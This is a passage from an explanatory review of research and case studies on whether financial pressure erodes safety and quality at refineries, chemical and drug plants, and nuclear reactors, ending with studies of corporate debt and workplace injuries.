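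A shortage of finance raised releases more where enforcement and outside monitoring were weak. It also affected small polluters much more than large ones, which regulators watch more closely. Firms spent more on pollution control in areas where the air failed national standards and penalties were heavy, and less elsewhere, apparently saving money where they were least likely to be penalized.

Some results do not fit the idea that firms pollute because they cannot afford to do otherwise. *Do Repatriation Tax Holidays Promote Corporate Social Responsibility?* found that companies which brought money home in the 2004 tax holiday improved their social responsibility scores, but scores improved more at companies that were not short of finance. These scores cover much more than pollution, so this only partly conflicts with Xu and Kim. *Government Environmental Financial Assistance and Corporate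 Environmental Performance* found that firms had fewer EPA violations and severe environmental incidents after receiving government environmental loans, but not after receiving subsidies, which should work at least as well as loans if only cash mattered.

Managers may also pollute more to protect their own jobs. In *Managerial Career Concerns and Corporate Environmental Policies*, Kang, Kim and Kim (2024) studied what happened after state courts adopted a legal doctrine that makes it harder for executives to leave for a rival company. Toxic emissions rose at companies headquartered in those states, and rose most where the chief executive was at high risk of dismissal. Financial performance improved at the same companies, so this looks more like target pressure than cash pressure.

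### The Texas City explosion

The evidence on large explosions consists of individual cases rather than statistics. The explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 is probably the best documented. The Chemical Safety Board conducted 370 interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents for its *Investigation of the March 23, 2005, Explosion and Fire* (2007).

Workers restarting a unit overfilled a distillation tower with flammable liquid. Several instruments that should have warned them failed. Three emergency valves opened to relieve the pressure, and the liquid flowed into a blowdown drum, a vessel with a chimney open to the air. The drum overflowed, and liquid shot out of the top. Vapour from the liquid caught fire and exploded. All 15 people who died were in or near contractors' trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet to the unit.

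BP took over the refinery in its 1999 merger with Amoco. BP's chief executive, John Browne, then ordered the 25 percent cut in refinery spending, even though much of the equipment at Texas City was in disrepair, according to EHS Today's *Anatomy of a Tragedy*. CSB's full report describes a 2002 study that warned of a major accident, a 2003 audit that called the condition of the infrastructure "poor", and a list of risks for 2005 that included "Texas City kills someone". The refinery had three fatal accidents in the year before the explosion, the NZ Herald reported. In late 2004, BP's refinery executives nevertheless issued a "challenge" to cut the budget by another 25 percent.

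CSB's *The 20th Anniversary of the 2005 Fatal BP America Refinery Explosion* (2025) reports that the cuts affected major maintenance shutdowns, training courses, fire drills and safety committee meetings. Spending decisions also left too few people at the control board and weakened equipment maintenance. Some employees in key jobs had worked 12-hour shifts for up to 39 days in a row, and the investigators thought fatigue had probably contributed to their mistakes.

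The clearest link between financial pressure and the Texas City explosion is the blowdown drum, which dated from the 1950s. Attempts to replace it had failed because of cost. A flare system, which burns off escaping vapour, would have been safer. Oil & Gas Journal reported that most other refineries had already phased out blowdown drums of this design.

Financial pressure could plausibly have contributed through staffing and training, but this link is weaker because well-trained, rested operators also make mistakes. The 2005 budget challenge came only a few months before the explosion, so it had little time to affect safety. Cost had little to do with the location of the trailers, which BP had put near the unit for the contractors' convenience. If BP had moved them, the explosion would have killed far fewer people, perhaps nobody, whatever the budget.

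EHS Today reported that BP, whose own investigation had not blamed budget decisions, disputed the Board's view. *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP* (Dittrick, 2007) reports that after the Board voted 5–0 to approve its final report, BP disagreed with parts of it but did not specify which. BP did accept that the drum was unsafe and promised to eliminate equipment of that kind. The two accounts differ partly in how far back they trace the cause. Someone who agrees that operators overfilled the tower can still ask why they had so little training and such old equipment.

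BP was also highly profitable at the time, so a lack of money at the parent company does not explain why the refinery was short of it. Studies of firms that struggle to raise finance therefore do not describe this case well. BP could have paid for a flare but chose not to, which fits a drive to meet cost targets better than cash pressure. This suggests that a plant can be underfunded even when its parent company is rich.

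### How the injury rate misled BP and its regulator

BP had taken the refinery's falling injury rate as a sign that conditions there were improving. At the Board's urging, BP set up an independent panel under former secretary of state James Baker. The panel reported in January 2007 that BP had made the same mistake about its American refineries in general, and concluded that this had "created a false sense of confidence" (quoted by Elliott and colleagues). It also doubted that BP was the only company with such problems.

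OSHA made a similar mistake. According to Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report*, the Board found that OSHA concentrated its inspections on workplaces with high injury rates and so paid less attention to rare disasters. A refinery could therefore attract fewer inspections as its injury rate fell, even while its equipment decayed. In response to the Board, OSHA's enforcement director said the agency had made a great effort to send its inspectors where they were needed, CBS News reported.

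Since 2010, refineries have had an industry standard for counting safety events such as leaks of dangerous material. Researchers could eventually use these counts to test whether budget cuts weaken process safety.

The Board also found that BP had never formally reviewed how its budget and staff cuts would affect safety. American rules require such a review when a plant changes its equipment or chemicals, but not when it cuts its budget or reorganises its staff. The Board believed that a review would have made the explosion less likely, and it asked OSHA to extend the requirement to these changes. By March 2025, 25 of the investigation's 26 recommendations had been resolved satisfactorily. Only the request to OSHA was still open, and the Board rated the agency's response unacceptable.

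### Bhopal

The Bhopal disaster is a clearer case of an accident at a plant that was losing money. On the night of 2 December 1984, water entered a tank of methyl isocyanate, a highly toxic liquid used to make pesticides, at a plant run by Union Carbide's Indian subsidiary. The reaction released roughly 40 tonnes of gas over the city and killed thousands of people. The disaster also led the American chemical industry to adopt its Responsible Care safety code.

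Pesticide sales had been disappointing for several years, and the plant had cut its staff. Three systems that might have limited the disaster were not in use that night. The plant had shut down the refrigeration that kept the tank cool, the scrubber meant to neutralise escaping gas was on standby, and the flare meant to burn it was out of service for repairs.

Union Carbide argued that a disgruntled employee deliberately put the water into the tank. Others believe it leaked in while workers were washing pipes. Sabotage would explain how the reaction began but not why the refrigeration was off, and a plant that stores such a dangerous chemical needs protection against both sabotage and accidents. The company also maintained that the scrubber and flare could not have handled so much gas even if they had been working. If so, the plant's design was more at fault than its recent cost-cutting,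 and only the lack of refrigeration closely links the shortage of money to the scale of the disaster.

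## Does price pressure lower the quality of medicines?

A chemical plant that neglects its controls endangers its workers and neighbours, while a drug factory that does so endangers patients. They may swallow a pill with too little active ingredient or receive an injection contaminated with bacteria, and often nobody connects the harm with the factory.

Low prices and high revenue could both put patients at risk. A drug that sells for very little may not earn its maker enough to pay for clean rooms, testing and spare equipment. A drug that earns billions gives its maker a reason to play down evidence that the drug itself is harmful. Nearly all the statistical research is about low prices, and most of it covers generic drugs, the copies that rival firms may sell once the original maker's patents expire.

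### Why buyers choose on price

The Hatch-Waxman Act of 1984 lets a firm win US approval for a generic by showing that the drug is equivalent to the original, without repeating the original's clinical trials. Generics now fill nine out of ten American prescriptions, according to Tradeoffs (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves each generic and sets minimum standards for the factories that make them.

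Two factories can follow the same design, one with trained staff and good raw materials, the other with poorly trained staff and equipment that no longer measures accurately. In *Prescription for Trouble* (2025), George Ball, a business professor who used to manage factories that made medical products, told a Senate committee that almost nobody in the supply chain can tell their products apart.

In a 2013 paper on generic injections, FDA officials Janet Woodcock and Marta Wosińska wrote that hospitals and clinics treated competing versions of a drug "as perfect substitutes" (quoted by RAPS, a regulatory affairs society). A manufacturer that spent more on maintenance or testing could not charge more for its product, they argued, so it had a reason to spend less. They called the basic problem "the inability of the market to observe and reward quality", according to Policy & Medicine's *FDA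 Drug Shortages*.

A patient rarely knows which company made a generic pill, and if it fails to work, the patient will probably blame the illness. Airline passengers cannot judge safety well either, but they know which airline they are flying with, and a crash makes the news.

Purchasing contracts add to the pressure. FDA's *Drug Shortages* (2019), the report of a task force that Congress had asked for, describes "low-price clauses" that let a buying group walk away from a contract if another manufacturer offers a lower price. Penalties for failing to deliver are sometimes weak. Robert Califf, a former head of the agency, has heard similar complaints in private. He adds in *The Much-Feared FDA Form 483, Part 3* that a manufacturer often cannot raise its price even when its costs go up. Both accounts rely largely on what manufacturers say about their customers, and the task force asked for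 more systematic study of the contracts.

### Shortages of cheap drugs

Poor manufacturing often becomes apparent through a shortage, because a factory that finds contamination or fails an inspection may have to stop production. The FDA task force examined 163 drugs that ran short between 2013 and 2017. The median time since approval was almost 35 years, and 63 percent of the drugs were injections. The median price was $11.05 for an injection and $2.27 for a pill or capsule.

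Pharmaceutical Executive reported that manufacturing or quality problems accounted for 62 percent of the shortages. The causes of another 18 percent were unknown. FDA's *To Help Reduce Drug Shortages, We Need Manufacturers to Sell Quality* attributes 12 percent to unexpected demand, 5 percent to natural disasters and 3 percent to decisions to stop making the drug.

In most markets a shortage would raise the price and draw in new suppliers. But a new drug supplier must first win FDA approval, and an existing one may need permission from several countries to expand. In *The economics of generic drug shortages*, Wosińska and Conti also blame contracts that keep prices from adjusting.

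All this makes it plausible that low prices cause poor manufacturing, but most of the drugs in the task force's sample were both old and hard to make. Injections must be sterile, so a small lapse that wouldn't stop a tablet line can shut down an injection line. Separating out the effect of price requires a price change unrelated to the factories.

Yurukoglu, Liebman and Ridley studied drug shortages around the mid-2000s, when Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, changed how it paid for drugs that doctors administer. Shortages then rose more for drugs with a larger share of Medicare patients. They also rose more where payments to doctors and hospitals fell further, and where manufacturers' prices fell further. The first result is the most useful, because a drug's share of older patients depends on the disease it treats, not on how well the manufacturer runs its factory.

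This is the most direct evidence that lower prices disrupt the supply of medicines. It is weaker evidence about quality, because a manufacturer can respond to a lower price by closing a production line or keeping less spare capacity, and either can cause a shortage even if no drugs are defective. The FDA also became stricter with foreign manufacturers after 2008, which could have caused shortages of the same kinds of drugs.

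### Do buyers really ignore quality?

Buyers consider more than price. *In Defense of the Middleman* (Ishitani, 2025) links individual drugs to FDA inspection reports and recall notices from 2000 to 2022. Over those years, 57 percent of factories failed at least one inspection, counting a milder grade for which the FDA leaves the remedy to the firm. About 28 percent of factories received the worst grade. Twelve percent of drugs had a recall serious enough to threaten patients' health.

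Ishitani then compared purchases of affected drugs with purchases of other drugs before and after each announcement, a form of difference-in-differences. A recall cut wholesalers' and pharmacies' purchases by 60 percent, and the effect lasted up to ten years. A failed inspection, even a serious one, made little difference.

She concludes that these buyers care more about reliable supply than about quality itself. A recall interrupts deliveries, while a factory that fails an inspection usually keeps shipping. She estimated from about 68,000 purchasing auctions that buyers would pay 2 percent more for a drug whose probability of a future recall was 10 percent lower. That is about 22 cents for an injection at the task force's median price.

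Woodcock and Wosińska wrote about hospitals and clinics, while Ishitani studied wholesalers and pharmacies, so both accounts may be right about the buyers they cover. Her results are also consistent with price competition doing harm. A manufacturer gains something by avoiding recalls but very little by keeping its factory fit to pass an inspection. Firms also have some choice over whether to recall a drug, so a buyer who punishes recalls gives them a reason not to announce one.

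### More competitors, more serious recalls

That temptation may explain why products with more competition had more recalls due to manufacturing faults in *Product competition, managerial discretion, and manufacturing recalls in the U.S. pharmaceutical industry* (Ball, Shah and Wowak, 2018). The study covered twelve years of recalls, 939 of them at 64 firms according to Mendoza College of Business, and measured each product's competition using the Orange Book, the FDA's register of approved drugs and their equivalents.

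Serious recalls, where managers have little choice, were more common under competition, while minor recalls, where they have more choice, were less common. Ball and his colleagues suggest that firms under competition relax their standards and also avoid recalls when they can get away with it. Lower standards alone should have increased both kinds. The total number of recalls would therefore understate the effect on quality, much as total injury counts can understate the danger at a firm whose workers fear for their jobs.

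Their study uses the number of competing products as a rough proxy for price pressure and does not measure price or profit. *The Evolution of Supply and Demand in Markets for Generic Drugs* (Frank, McGuire and Nason, 2021) points to price spikes and lasting high margins on some generics, so a drug can have approved rivals and still be very profitable. Older drugs also tend to have more competitors, and if they come from older production lines, age could account for some of the recalls.

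Economic theory is also inconclusive. When someone else fixes the price, competition should improve quality, as it improved service on American airlines before 1978. When firms set their own prices, some models predict that competition lowers quality and others predict that it raises quality, according to Ball and colleagues.

### Offshore plants and fading routines

Low prices encourage firms to move production to cheaper places, and several studies have examined whether quality suffers when they do. In one of the first, published in 2011, John Gray, Aleda Roth and Michael Leiblein compared FDA inspection results for drug plants in Puerto Rico with those for similar plants on the American mainland. They found a greater risk of quality problems in Puerto Rico.

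Puerto Rico is American territory under the same regulator as the mainland, so weaker law cannot explain the gap in quality risk between plants in the two places. Gray and his colleagues also found that quality was unrelated to a plant's distance from headquarters, the education of people living nearby or the number of similar plants in the area, according to Medical Xpress (2011). They concluded that headquarters had trouble passing on knowledge across cultural differences, and Gray said in Fierce Pharma's *Study finds quality risk gap between U.S., Puerto Rico plants* that he meant mainly language.

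They reached this explanation by elimination, so something they did not measure could be responsible. The study also offers little evidence about price pressure, because the plants belonged to large American multinationals that were not short of cash. These companies may have built plants in Puerto Rico to save money, but the plants' later problems could have had a different cause.

Quality can also slip without anyone deciding to save money. *Decay, shock, and renewal* (Anand, Gray and Siemsen, 2012) followed drug plants around the world through successive FDA inspections. It found that staff commonly drifted away from the routines that protect quality, much faster at some plants than at others, and that an inspection halted the drift. The University of Illinois News Bureau reported that such drift makes products less consistent over time and is common even in strictly regulated industries.

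Anand and his colleagues' finding matters because foreign plants can go years without an inspection. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office reported that the FDA had not inspected 61 percent of them in the previous five years. Low prices might speed up the drift, since retraining staff costs money, but a study of time between inspections cannot show whether they do.

### Generics from India

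The largest recent study links factories to patient harm. The FDA treats where each generic is made as confidential, so Noh, Gray, Ball and two colleagues (2025) used drug labels to work it out. They matched 2,443 drugs made in the United States and in emerging economies, mostly India, by active ingredient, dosage form and how patients take them. They then counted reports of hospitalisation, disability, death and other serious outcomes.

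The Indian drugs had 54 percent more such reports after adjustment for sales volume and other factors, according to the Kelley School of Business. Older drugs accounted for the result. Gray attributes this to falling prices and growing competition as a drug ages, which may lead firms to compromise on quality.

The study infers this price pressure from a drug's age. American and Indian factories making the same older drug sell it in the same market, so low prices alone cannot explain why the Indian version had more reports. Low prices could explain the difference only in combination with something else, for example if oversight was weaker in India or if the firms most eager to cut costs had moved there.

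The reports are also unverified. Ball argues that random errors in them would have hidden a difference rather than created one. But if patients or doctors report problems with some companies' drugs more readily than with others', the errors are not random and could create a difference. According to the Deccan Herald, an alliance of Indian drug makers replied that its members' factories face "far greater scrutiny" because they supply many countries.

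The FDA has usually warned Indian plants weeks or months before an inspection, but it gives American plants little or no notice. Ball and his colleagues compared inspections of the same Indian plants with and without warning, in a working paper he described to the Senate. The odds of the worst grade were nearly 250 percent higher when inspections were unannounced. If 10 percent of announced inspections ended in that grade, about 28 percent of surprise inspections would. Some of the increase may reflect a real decline at the plants, because the surprise inspections came later and the pandemic had interrupted inspections.

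### The Intas plant and the cisplatin shortage

In 2023, FDA inspectors reported that employees at a plant owned by the Indian company Intas Pharmaceuticals had poured acid over quality records to prevent their review. The plant was one of only two suppliers of the cancer drug cisplatin to the United States, and a months-long shortage followed. The physicians Kevin Schulman and Arthur Kellermann give this account in a 2026 article attached to the Senate testimony of Clark-Joseph (2026), in *Poisoned Pills*.

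Schulman and Kellermann blame relentless cost pressure for lapses across the industry, but they offer no evidence about Intas's prices, budgets or instructions to staff. The acid shows that employees wanted to hide something. They may have been covering up cheap methods, protecting themselves from blame or keeping a busy line running. The last of these would be a response to production pressure.

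A plant with so few rivals also has some protection from its regulator. After investigators linked adulterated Chinese heparin, a blood thinner, to deaths in 2008, the FDA grew stricter and more than 200 drugs ran short. The agency later let some factories it had banned keep shipping scarce drugs.

### Do cheaper versions have lower quality?

Valisure, a laboratory co-founded by Adam Clark-Joseph, found no relationship between price and quality when it tested 25 drugs from 359 suppliers for contaminants, dose and how fast they dissolve. It rated 72 percent of suppliers green and 15 percent red, its worst grade, though a red grade does not necessarily mean that a product breaks the law. Valisure sells drug testing, so it gains if buyers demand more of it.

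Valisure found that good and bad versions of a drug sell for similar prices. We would expect this if buyers cannot see quality, so it does not show that price pressure is harmless. Some manufacturers do make good drugs at today's prices, however, so low prices do not make poor quality unavoidable. A better test of price pressure would follow the same factory before and after its prices fell.

### Vioxx and the cost of admitting harm

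High revenue creates a different temptation from price pressure. Merck launched the painkiller Vioxx in 1999 and sold about $2.5 billion of it in 2003, roughly a tenth of the company's revenue. The dispute over Vioxx was about what Merck knew of the drug's effect on the heart, not about how the drug was manufactured.

In March 2000 Merck received the results of a trial that compared Vioxx with naproxen, an older painkiller, in about 8,000 patients. Vioxx was easier on the stomach, but 20 patients taking it had heart attacks, against 4 on naproxen. Merck's research chief wrote to colleagues that the cardiovascular events were "clearly there".

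Merck argued publicly that naproxen had protected the heart. For this to explain the whole fivefold gap in heart attacks, naproxen would have had to prevent 80 percent of them, far more than aspirin does. The explanation was strained but possible, because there were so few cases that the true ratio could have been as low as about 1.7, which would require naproxen to prevent only about 40 percent.

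The published article counted only 17 of the 20 heart attacks. The journal's editors later complained that some of its authors had known about the other three. The authors replied that those three happened after a cut-off date set in advance.

Merck withdrew Vioxx in September 2004, after a trial found roughly twice as many heart attacks and strokes among patients taking the drug as among those taking a placebo. Merck put the impact at $2.5 billion, according to a USA Today headline cited in *Pharmaceutical Product Recalls*. The company argued in its defence that it had run the trials itself, given the results to the FDA and acted quickly once it had a clear answer. In 2007 it agreed to pay $4.85 billion to settle most of the lawsuits, without admitting fault.

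Merck was not short of cash, but each additional year its drug stayed on the market brought in billions of dollars in sales. That gave the company a motive to interpret ambiguous evidence in the drug's favor, though executives who believe in a drug may do the same when little money is at stake. To separate the effect of money from that of belief, researchers would have to compare how quickly firms acted on similar warnings about drugs with large and small sales.

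## What happened when nuclear plants were sold to competitive power companies?

The sale of American nuclear plants came close to giving researchers a rare comparison between two groups of firms that do the same dangerous work under the same safety rules and differ mainly in how they earn money. Until the late 1990s, regulated utilities ran the whole industry. Many states then opened their electricity markets to competition, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 reactors to independent power producers, which earn money only by selling power on the wholesale market. Utilities kept the other reactors, and the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to regulate the safety of both groups. Airline deregulation had affected every airline at once, so it left no such comparison group.

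The sales shifted most of the cost of idle or poorly run reactors from customers to the new owners' shareholders. Before the sales, state regulators set a utility's prices to cover its costs and provide a return on its invested capital, so its profit depended little on how well its plants ran (Benson 2019, *Unbundling the Atom*). Picker (2011), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency in the U.S. Nuclear Power Industry*, put the profit from one more hour of operation at a typical plant at about $120,000, or $2.9 million a day.

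Hausman (2014) reports in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* that some policymakers feared the new owners would ignore safety, while others expected them to make the reactors safer by managing them better.

The new owners were under strong pressure to produce power but were not short of cash. An existing reactor costs much less to run than the coal and gas plants it competes with, so companies selling at market prices in these years earned what Hausman calls "tremendous operating profits". The sales are therefore evidence about what happens when a firm gains a large reward for output, but they offer little evidence about firms whose margins are too thin to pay for safety.

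### More hours of operation

The reward clearly increased output. Davis and Wolfram (2012), in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency*, followed American reactors from 1970 to 2009 and found that the sales, and the mergers that came with them, were associated with a 10 percent increase in operating performance, mostly from shorter outages. *Electricity market deregulation and environmental regulation* (2019) later replicated the increase in output.

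The extra electricity was worth about $2.5 billion a year. Benson reports that higher operating costs and capital spending offset about 14 percent of that, or some $350 million. The new owners appear to have spent more on their plants than they otherwise would have, although some of the money probably went toward raising output. Lei, Tsai and Kleit (2017), in *Deregulation and Investment in Generation Capacity*, found that owners of deregulated reactors were more likely to invest in running them above their original power limit, in some cases by up to 20 percent.

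Shorter outages could be good or bad for safety. Most reactors have to shut down to refuel, and crews use the time for inspections and repairs they cannot do while the reactor is running. Refuelling outages in the United States fell from 80 days in 1997 to 33 days in 2017. Crews may finish sooner because managers have planned the work better or because the crews check less, and output figures do not show which.

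Competition does not always improve how reactors run. When Benson extended the analysis to nearly all the world's reactors, he found large gains in reliability in the United States and Canada but modest gains or none elsewhere.

### Did the reactors become less safe?

Hausman used difference-in-differences to compare sold reactors with those that utilities kept, controlling for plant differences such as size and technology. Half the sales had taken place by about 2001. She used four main measures of safety, each with its own weakness.

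| Measure | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Initiating events | Unplanned changes in power that indicate a malfunction | An idle reactor can hardly have one |
| Fires | Fires at the plant | Very few occur |
| Escalated enforcement actions | The NRC's response to more serious violations | Depends on how closely inspectors look |
| Radiation exposure | The dose that workers receive | Falls when outages are shorter, because workers receive much of their dose then |

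All four fell at the sold reactors relative to the others. The estimates were imprecise because unsafe events are rare, but Hausman found similar results when she varied the analysis. The sold reactors also ran for more hours, which gave them more opportunity to malfunction. If a reactor runs 10 percent longer with the same number of malfunctions, its malfunction rate per hour falls by 9 percent.

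Studies using such data can reliably detect only large effects. Suppose that each group of reactors would have had 250 emergency shutdowns over several years without any sales. By the standard used earlier for airline accidents, a study would reliably detect an effect only if the sales changed the number of shutdowns in one group by about a quarter. A 10 percent improvement or deterioration would usually go unnoticed.

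Utilities and states also did not choose at random which reactors to sell. If the sold reactors had been having an unusually bad few years, they would probably have improved under any owner. The sales also gave a few large companies more reactors, and by 2012 the three largest controlled a third of the country's nuclear capacity. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from experienced operators replacing utilities that had only one or two reactors. A utility could have arranged for such an operator to take over without entering a competitive market.

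### The dispute over emergency shutdowns

Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, re-examined the evidence that the sales reduced initiating events, which they define as unplanned emergency shutdowns. After they corrected several problems with the data and methods in that research, the estimated effect was much smaller and less significant.

The effect also depended on data from 2008 and 2009. It was statistically insignificant when Lei and Tsai used only data from before 2008, and again when they used the later data but left out those two years. Half the sales were complete by 2001, so better management should have begun to show in the shutdown figures well before 2008. Even if the new owners needed several years to replace old equipment and retrain staff, the improvement should have lasted beyond 2009.

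Hausman answered their criticisms in a short reply, *Comment*, in the same issue of the journal (Hausman, 2019). Lei and Tsai's paper covered only initiating events, so her findings on fires, enforcement and radiation exposure still stand, though they have the weaknesses already described. There is still little sign that the sales made reactors more dangerous, but the evidence that they made reactors safer is weaker than it first appeared.

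Competition may have created one new danger unrelated to how owners ran their reactors. Nuclear fuel keeps producing heat after a reactor shuts down, and the pumps that cool it normally run on electricity from the grid. At Fukushima in 2011, an earthquake cut the plant off from the grid and a tsunami then destroyed its emergency generators. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted.

Tsai, in *Electricity Market Restructuring, Grid Reliability, and Nuclear Power Plant Safety*, examined every case between 1990 and 2011 in which a grid fault shut down an American reactor or cut off its outside power. He estimated how long each reactor went without such an event and found that the risk rose significantly once its region had a competitive wholesale market. The increase came mainly from unexpected disturbances, as the new markets sent more electricity over longer distances than the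 grid's designers had planned for. Equipment failure and human error on the grid did not account for it, so Tsai found no support for the idea that companies had neglected their power lines to save money.

These events were rare, and most reactors had no more than a handful over two decades. Tsai's results do not directly contradict Hausman's, because Tsai compared regions with and without competitive markets rather than reactors with different kinds of owner. But they mean that a reactor can become more exposed to danger even if its owner is as careful as before.

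### Why an unsafe plant is expensive to own

Hausman attributes her results to the cost of shutdowns. A serious malfunction can close a reactor for months, and the NRC can order an unsafe plant to stay closed. A company that sells power at market prices then loses all its profit from the plant and must also pay for repairs. A regulated utility loses much less because its prices still cover most of its costs.

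The argument is strongest for precautions that do not interrupt production, such as training or spare parts. If a company that sells power at market prices cuts $10 million a year from its maintenance budget, it loses money if the cut causes more than 83 extra hours of lost output, or about three and a half days. A utility that can pass the cost of the outage on to its customers may save money even if the reactor is idle for a month.

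Precautions that require the reactor to stop are different. Suppose a repair takes *d* days and reduces the probability of a shutdown lasting *D* days by Δp. Leaving aside the cost of the repair itself, the owner gains by stopping if

Δp × D > d

The price of electricity does not affect whether a preventive repair is financially worthwhile, because a higher price raises the cost of stopping now and the cost of a long shutdown later by the same proportion. A two-day repair that might prevent a one-year shutdown is worthwhile if it lowers the probability of that shutdown by at least 0.55 percentage points (2 ÷ 365). Unlike the mines that Charles and colleagues studied, a reactor normally runs at full power whatever the price, and its owner earns more mainly by keeping it running.

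The condition also leaves out the harm an accident does to everyone else. Because of limited liability, the owner will sometimes keep a reactor running when it should be shut down. Hausman acknowledges this and says the industry will always need strict safety regulation. She also points out that the risk of a catastrophe cannot be measured directly. Her results bear on that risk only if reactors with fewer small failures are also less likely to have a disaster, and evidence from chemical plants gives some reason to doubt that.

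Her explanation is weakest for a plant that is about to close. If the owner plans to shut a reactor permanently in 60 days, it can lose at most 60 days of output in an accident, and the same two-day repair is worthwhile only if it lowers the probability of an accident by at least 3.3 percentage points. Hausman warns that such an owner might skip some repairs. In the following decade, low electricity prices led owners to close several reactors early, and her results may not apply to those reactors because they come from a more profitable period.

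### Cost-cutting at Millstone

The best-known case of cost-cutting at American nuclear plants happened under price regulation, before the sales began. Northeast Utilities owned the three-reactor Millstone plant in Connecticut. In *The Strategic Destruction of Northeast Utilities*, MacAvoy and Rosenthal report that the company set out in the mid-1980s to become a low-cost producer, a strategy then fashionable among management consultants, and kept to it for about ten years despite fierce resistance from employees, regulators and the public. The company achieved much of the saving it wanted.

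For some time the strategy looked successful. MacAvoy and Rosenthal's *Corporate Profit and Nuclear Safety* describes how profits, the share price and executives' pay all rose while the plants had increasingly severe failures and the NRC took more and more action against them. By the spring of 1996 all three reactors were shut. Two stayed shut for more than two years, and the company decided on economic grounds never to restart the third.

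Marty Bowling, who led the recovery of one of the reactors, blamed the trouble on "ineffective leadership", Nuclear Engineering International reported. He thought poor leaders had damaged the plant's processes for finding and correcting its own faults. This partly competes with the cost-cutting explanation, since a plant can spend generously and still ignore its staff's warnings. But the same leaders set the budgets, and it is hard to tell from a single case how much damage came from underfunding and how much from managing the money badly.

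### What differed between Millstone and the sold reactors?

Price regulation probably made cutting costs more attractive. A regulated utility can keep some of what it saves until regulators next review its prices, and can expect customers to bear part of the cost if a reactor shuts down. A market seller that made the same cuts would lose money as soon as outages lengthened.

But regulation cannot be the whole explanation. Northeast Utilities brought in teams from PECO Energy, Carolina Power & Light and Virginia Power to help rescue the plant. All three were regulated utilities at the time, and they evidently ran their own reactors well enough to be asked to help.

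The savings at Millstone appeared in each year's accounts, while the shutdown came about a decade after the strategy began. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a loss of $1 billion ten years from now is worth $386 million today, and an executive who expects to leave sooner may ignore it. This incentive is closer to target pressure than to cash pressure, and a market seller's managers could face it too. Hausman's explanation therefore depends on regulators acting quickly as well as firmly. The buyers of reactors after 1999 had also just seen what a long shutdown did to Northeast Utilities, which may have made them more careful.

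### The speed of change

In 2001, while the sales were still under way, Vicki Bier of the University of Wisconsin and four colleagues reviewed how deregulation had affected safety in American airlines, American railways and British nuclear power. They used interviews and documents for their Nuclear Regulatory Commission report, *Effects of Deregulation on Safety*. They concluded that deregulation was compatible with a reasonable safety record, especially where safety and productivity went together, but they found some harm to safety in all three industries.

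The reviewers warned most strongly about rapid change within companies. Mergers, staff cuts and greater use of contractors can all leave people in unfamiliar jobs, and faster changes are harder to manage. In Britain's electricity industry, companies cut staff so sharply that the reviewers worried about overtime and tired workers. However, Meiller (2001) reports in *Prof studies nuclear safety in deregulated landscape* that deregulation did not seem to make equipment less reliable in any of the three industries, and that some companies spent more on maintenance because breakdowns had become more expensive. Hausman later suggested that owners of American reactors had the same incentive.

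The warning about speed is compatible with Hausman's results, because a bad year or two just after a sale can go unnoticed in an average over many years. Bier and her colleagues were also concerned about the regulator, the NRC, which had lost roughly 20 percent of its staff and budget in the previous seven years, about as much as the FAA lost around the time of airline deregulation.

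## Do debt, earnings targets and buyouts raise injury rates?

Studies of a single industry often have too few accidents to analyze. Researchers in finance and accounting address this by pooling data from thousands of American factories, depots, warehouses and shops. This gives them far more data than studies of airlines or mines alone, but most of it covers everyday injuries. In 2012, falls on level ground caused 20 percent of American workplace injuries, while fires and explosions caused 0.23 percent, according to government figures that Cohn and Wardlaw reproduce.

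Many of the employers are not high-hazard firms either. Retailers and wholesalers supply nearly half the records in Cohn and Wardlaw's study. Its chemical plants had 2.0 injuries a year per 100 workers, half the rate in shops and a quarter of the rate among makers of sweets and soft drinks. A plant with few injuries can still have a serious risk of explosion, so this research is good evidence about ordinary care at work but only indirect evidence about disasters.

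### Debt and injuries

Cohn and Wardlaw matched injury records from 2002 to 2009 for about 25,400 workplaces to the accounts of the 2,251 listed companies that owned them. They compared each workplace that appeared more than once with itself over time, allowing for changes in its industry and state. When a company's debt rose by 22 percentage points of its assets (one standard deviation), its workplaces had 5.6 percent more injuries the following year. At an average workplace, that means 4.4 injuries per 100 workers instead of 4.1. Injuries serious enough to cause at least a full day of lost work rose by 6.5 percent. In industries that rely heavily on buildings and machinery, total injuries rose by 7.7 percent.

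The timing makes it unlikely that accidents caused the debt. Injuries were higher when a company had been more indebted in the previous two years, but were unrelated to the debt it took on later.

The results for cash fit the theory less well. Companies with more cash had fewer injuries, but this link disappeared when each workplace was compared only with itself over time. One possible reason is that heavy spending on safety leaves a company with less cash that year. Years with more cash are also usually busier, with more new workers and less time to train them, as in metal mines when prices are high. Either effect could hide a real benefit from extra cash, so it is useful to study changes in cash that come from outside the business.

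### Three outside changes in cash

Cohn and Wardlaw used three such changes: the 2004 tax holiday, the credit crisis of 2007–08 and the oil price swings of the 2000s. The tax holiday cut the rate on foreign profits from 35 percent to 5.25 percent, and companies brought home $312 billion. The oil test relies on producers spending oil money on their other businesses.

The table's third column gives the estimated effect as a share of the average injury rate. The last column gives Cohn and Wardlaw's estimate of how a one-standard-deviation rise in cash flow would affect the injury rate.

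| Event | Companies affected | Injuries at their workplaces | Effect of higher cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday, 2004 | Those with foreign profits | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis, 2007–08 | Those with much debt falling due | +2.8% | −11.9% |
| Oil prices, 2002–09 | Oil producers (non-oil workplaces only) | −2.2% if the price doubled | −8.4% |

The last column describes a very large change in cash flow. One standard deviation is about 15 percent of a company's assets, more than the typical company in the sample generates in a year. The crisis figure also looks too high, since the quoted estimate of the crisis's effect implies about 9 percent. The actual events had much smaller effects. The tax holiday, for example, prevented roughly one injury a year for every 1,000 workers.

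It is also the most convincing of the three tests, because injury rates in the two groups had moved almost identically beforehand. However, when Cohn and Wardlaw compared only workplaces in the same industry, the result was statistically significant in a Poisson model but not in an ordinary regression.

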